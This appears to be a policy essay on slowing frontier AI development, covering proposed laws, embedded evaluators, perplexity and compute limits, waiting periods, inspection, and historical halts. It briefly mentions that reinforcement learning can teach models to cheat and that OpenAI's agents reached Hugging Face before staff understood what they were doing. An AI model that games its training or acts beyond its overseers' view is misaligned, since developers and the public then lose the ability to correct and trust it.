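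Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer. He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and he wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Companies would need the government's help to agree on limits, because competitors that jointly hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

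By the end of November he had drawn up five principles for a federal law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes what they would require of companies at or near the frontier, and what Anthropic already does voluntarily:

| What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes its own risk reports |
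| Tests by the government or licensed testers, who could block a release or stop internal training | Gives outsiders no power to block a model |
| Outside evaluators inside every company | Has begun working with them |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
| No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed one training run by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models |

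Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more. Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin notes, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

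### What binds anyone today

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

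Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline without slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

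The evaluators have more specific agreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reports that the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's in October. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

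As of early December, Congress had passed none of the three major AI proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning about the internet.

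The United States and China have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei mentions in a footnote. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

### What a limit could apply to

Computing power is the easiest thing to cap because regulators can count chips. But a fixed cap gets weaker every year as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer can get nine times as much out of the same computing power after two years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady.

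OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limiting perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining, before it learns to hold conversations or carry out tasks. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another, the average (the square root of their product) would be 1/4, and the perplexity would be 1 divided by that, or 4. The model would have done as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. (Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.) Better models have lower perplexity, so a developer would agree not to go below a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

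A perplexity limit accounts for more efficient pretraining, which a cap on computing power does not. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought a perplexity limit was much better than using computing power alone for that reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. It doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining, when reinforcement learning trains them by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That could be dangerous, because trial and error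 can also teach a model to cheat.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. At most, a limit might therefore make one year's progress take almost two years. The effect could be smaller, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov also warns that the estimate may not apply to closed models.

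A waiting period targets recursive self-improvement more directly, but how much it slows research depends on how much better the new model is than the old one. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 120 days, and its old model doubles the speed of research while its new one triples it. Without a wait, the company does the equivalent of 360 days of unaided research in those 120 days. With Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait it would do 346, about 4 per cent less, and with a 90-day wait, the longest Amodei suggests, it would do 270, or 25 per cent less. During Anthropic's wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, so somebody has to decide whether, for example, a study of why the model makes mistakes counts as safety work if the results would also make the next model better.

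Limits on release protect the public from misuse but don't stop a company from using the model in its own research. They may even speed up that research by freeing chips that would have served customers.

### Who could check

Large data centres are hard to hide, because satellites can see them and they use a lot of electricity. But outsiders can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders would have to trust the company's figures unless someone independent could inspect the records behind them.

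Evaluators with employee-like access could do that. To check a 14-day wait, they could compare the date a model finished training with records of which teams used it and for what. They could also see whether a company had secretly trained a model on its own chips. They would have more trouble finding a training run on chips rented under another name, or noticing that a team had described capability research as safety work. Six people also can't follow everything in a large company. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's own staff had seen the warning signs separately and failed to connect them.

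Inspection can help make a numerical limit workable, as a nuclear treaty shows. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. American officials repeatedly accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, partly because the rock under the Soviet test site carried the waves unusually well and made explosions there seem bigger. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests on site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. A perplexity limit would cause similar disputes if developers chose their own test texts and graded their own results.

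Publishing the measurements also has a drawback. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams usually take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Giving the exact figures only to evaluators would reduce this problem, as long as the evaluators could say publicly whether a company had broken its limit.

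### The critics

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if AI companies' backers paid them well, they would depend on the people they were supposed to watch, but if they earned a fifth of what the companies' own staff did, they would soon apply for jobs there. He expects their relationship with the companies to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

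A law along the lines of Amodei's November principles would answer the objection about government force, because evaluators and testers would no longer need the company's permission. It wouldn't settle who pays the evaluators. A regulator could charge developers a compulsory fee and pay them itself. One of the main American bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is already funded by fees that banks can't cancel if they dislike its findings.

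David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry, or its biggest firms, gets regulators to serve its interests, for example through rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Amodei's rules would apply only near the frontier, so they would spare small companies. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also writes that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company looking to shelter behind regulation might be expected to oppose both positions.

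Sacks still has a point, because Anthropic is ahead and a law that slowed every company equally would help it stay there. The waiting period could have the opposite effect if it covered only models that advance the frontier, since it would then mostly slow the leader. Whom the law favoured would therefore depend on its details, which is a good reason not to let Anthropic write them.

Mowshowitz has almost the opposite complaint. Amodei says Anthropic sets an example that its competitors then copy, which he calls a "race to the top", and admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so spreading them isn't worth speeding up the race. He supports federal rules and also wants to keep liability.

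Other critics think a slowdown is impossible because somebody will refuse to take part. One sceptic told Scientific American that, even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk did endorse Amodei's September plan within hours, as did Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but their endorsements did not commit their companies to anything. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, disagreed with the plan.

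China is the harder case. Amodei argues that the United States has room for some caution because it is ahead, and that it can restrain China in other ways. He supports tighter export controls and three related bills. One, the Chip Security bill, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, which could also help inspectors. But according to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, which is less than the extra year or two he would like to spend on safety. The United States would therefore have to lengthen its lead, reach an agreement with China or accept a shorter slowdown than the one he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

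A short slowdown may still be worthwhile. A few months would have given OpenAI enough time to work out what its agents were doing before they reached Hugging Face, and hospitals enough time to install many of the repairs already available.

### How a slowdown can backfire

Bostrom favours a pause just before launch in many of his calculations, but he also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The least cautious developers might catch up. The leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another. If one were three months ahead and paused for six weeks while its rivals carried on, it would lose half its lead. If those rivals cared less about safety, the pause could leave the world worse off. A law that bound every American company would prevent this within the United States, but foreign developers could still catch up.

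Work can also continue in secret. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning biological weapons, with no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its weapons programme under the cover of civilian research, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992. A secret AI project would similarly have reason to hide its accidents, so other developers couldn't learn from them.

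A halt can prevent some progress, but it can also lead to a burst of progress once it ends. During a ban on large training runs, unused chips and untried ideas might accumulate. Something similar happened with nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing weapons in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections, but weapons designers kept working. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion people have ever caused. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb during the pause.

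A temporary halt may also be hard to end. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005. Parliament extended it repeatedly, and it was still in force twenty years later. Prolonging an AI halt in this way would also delay medical benefits, perhaps for longer than anyone intended. An expiry date helps only if politicians are willing to let the halt expire. Tying the end to a safety milestone, as OpenAI proposes for its limits, gives researchers a goal, but the halt could last indefinitely if nobody knew how to reach the milestone or if officials kept making it stricter.

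None of these harms is inevitable. Expanding monitoring or retraining doesn't give a careless rival the same chance to get ahead that a halt does, and a government could expand both while it debated how fast AI development should go.

### Two limits that held

The best-known voluntary halt in science concerned recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as adding new antibiotic resistance to bacteria, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the halt with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and many experiments had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive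 outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them as experience showed that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

The halt lasted only seven months and covered a short list of experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and no company yet had a product to sell. AI developers have enormous revenue at stake and don't need government grants. But there are also few of them, and they are vulnerable in a way the biologists weren't, because they all need advanced chips that only a handful of factories can make.

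The nuclear powers had a rivalry closer to today's. In 1963, two years after their informal halt to nuclear testing collapsed, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections each would allow. The treaty held because each side could detect the banned explosions from a distance, and because fallout in children's milk frightened parents. None of the three tested in the atmosphere again, but France and China, which hadn't signed, continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

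The treaty protected people from fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons, because testing moved underground. An AI agreement that covered only public releases might likewise keep dangerous tools away from criminals while companies went on building stronger ones for themselves. To slow the research, governments would need to agree on inspections inside data centres. The nuclear powers didn't give each other's scientists that kind of access until twenty-five years after the treaty.
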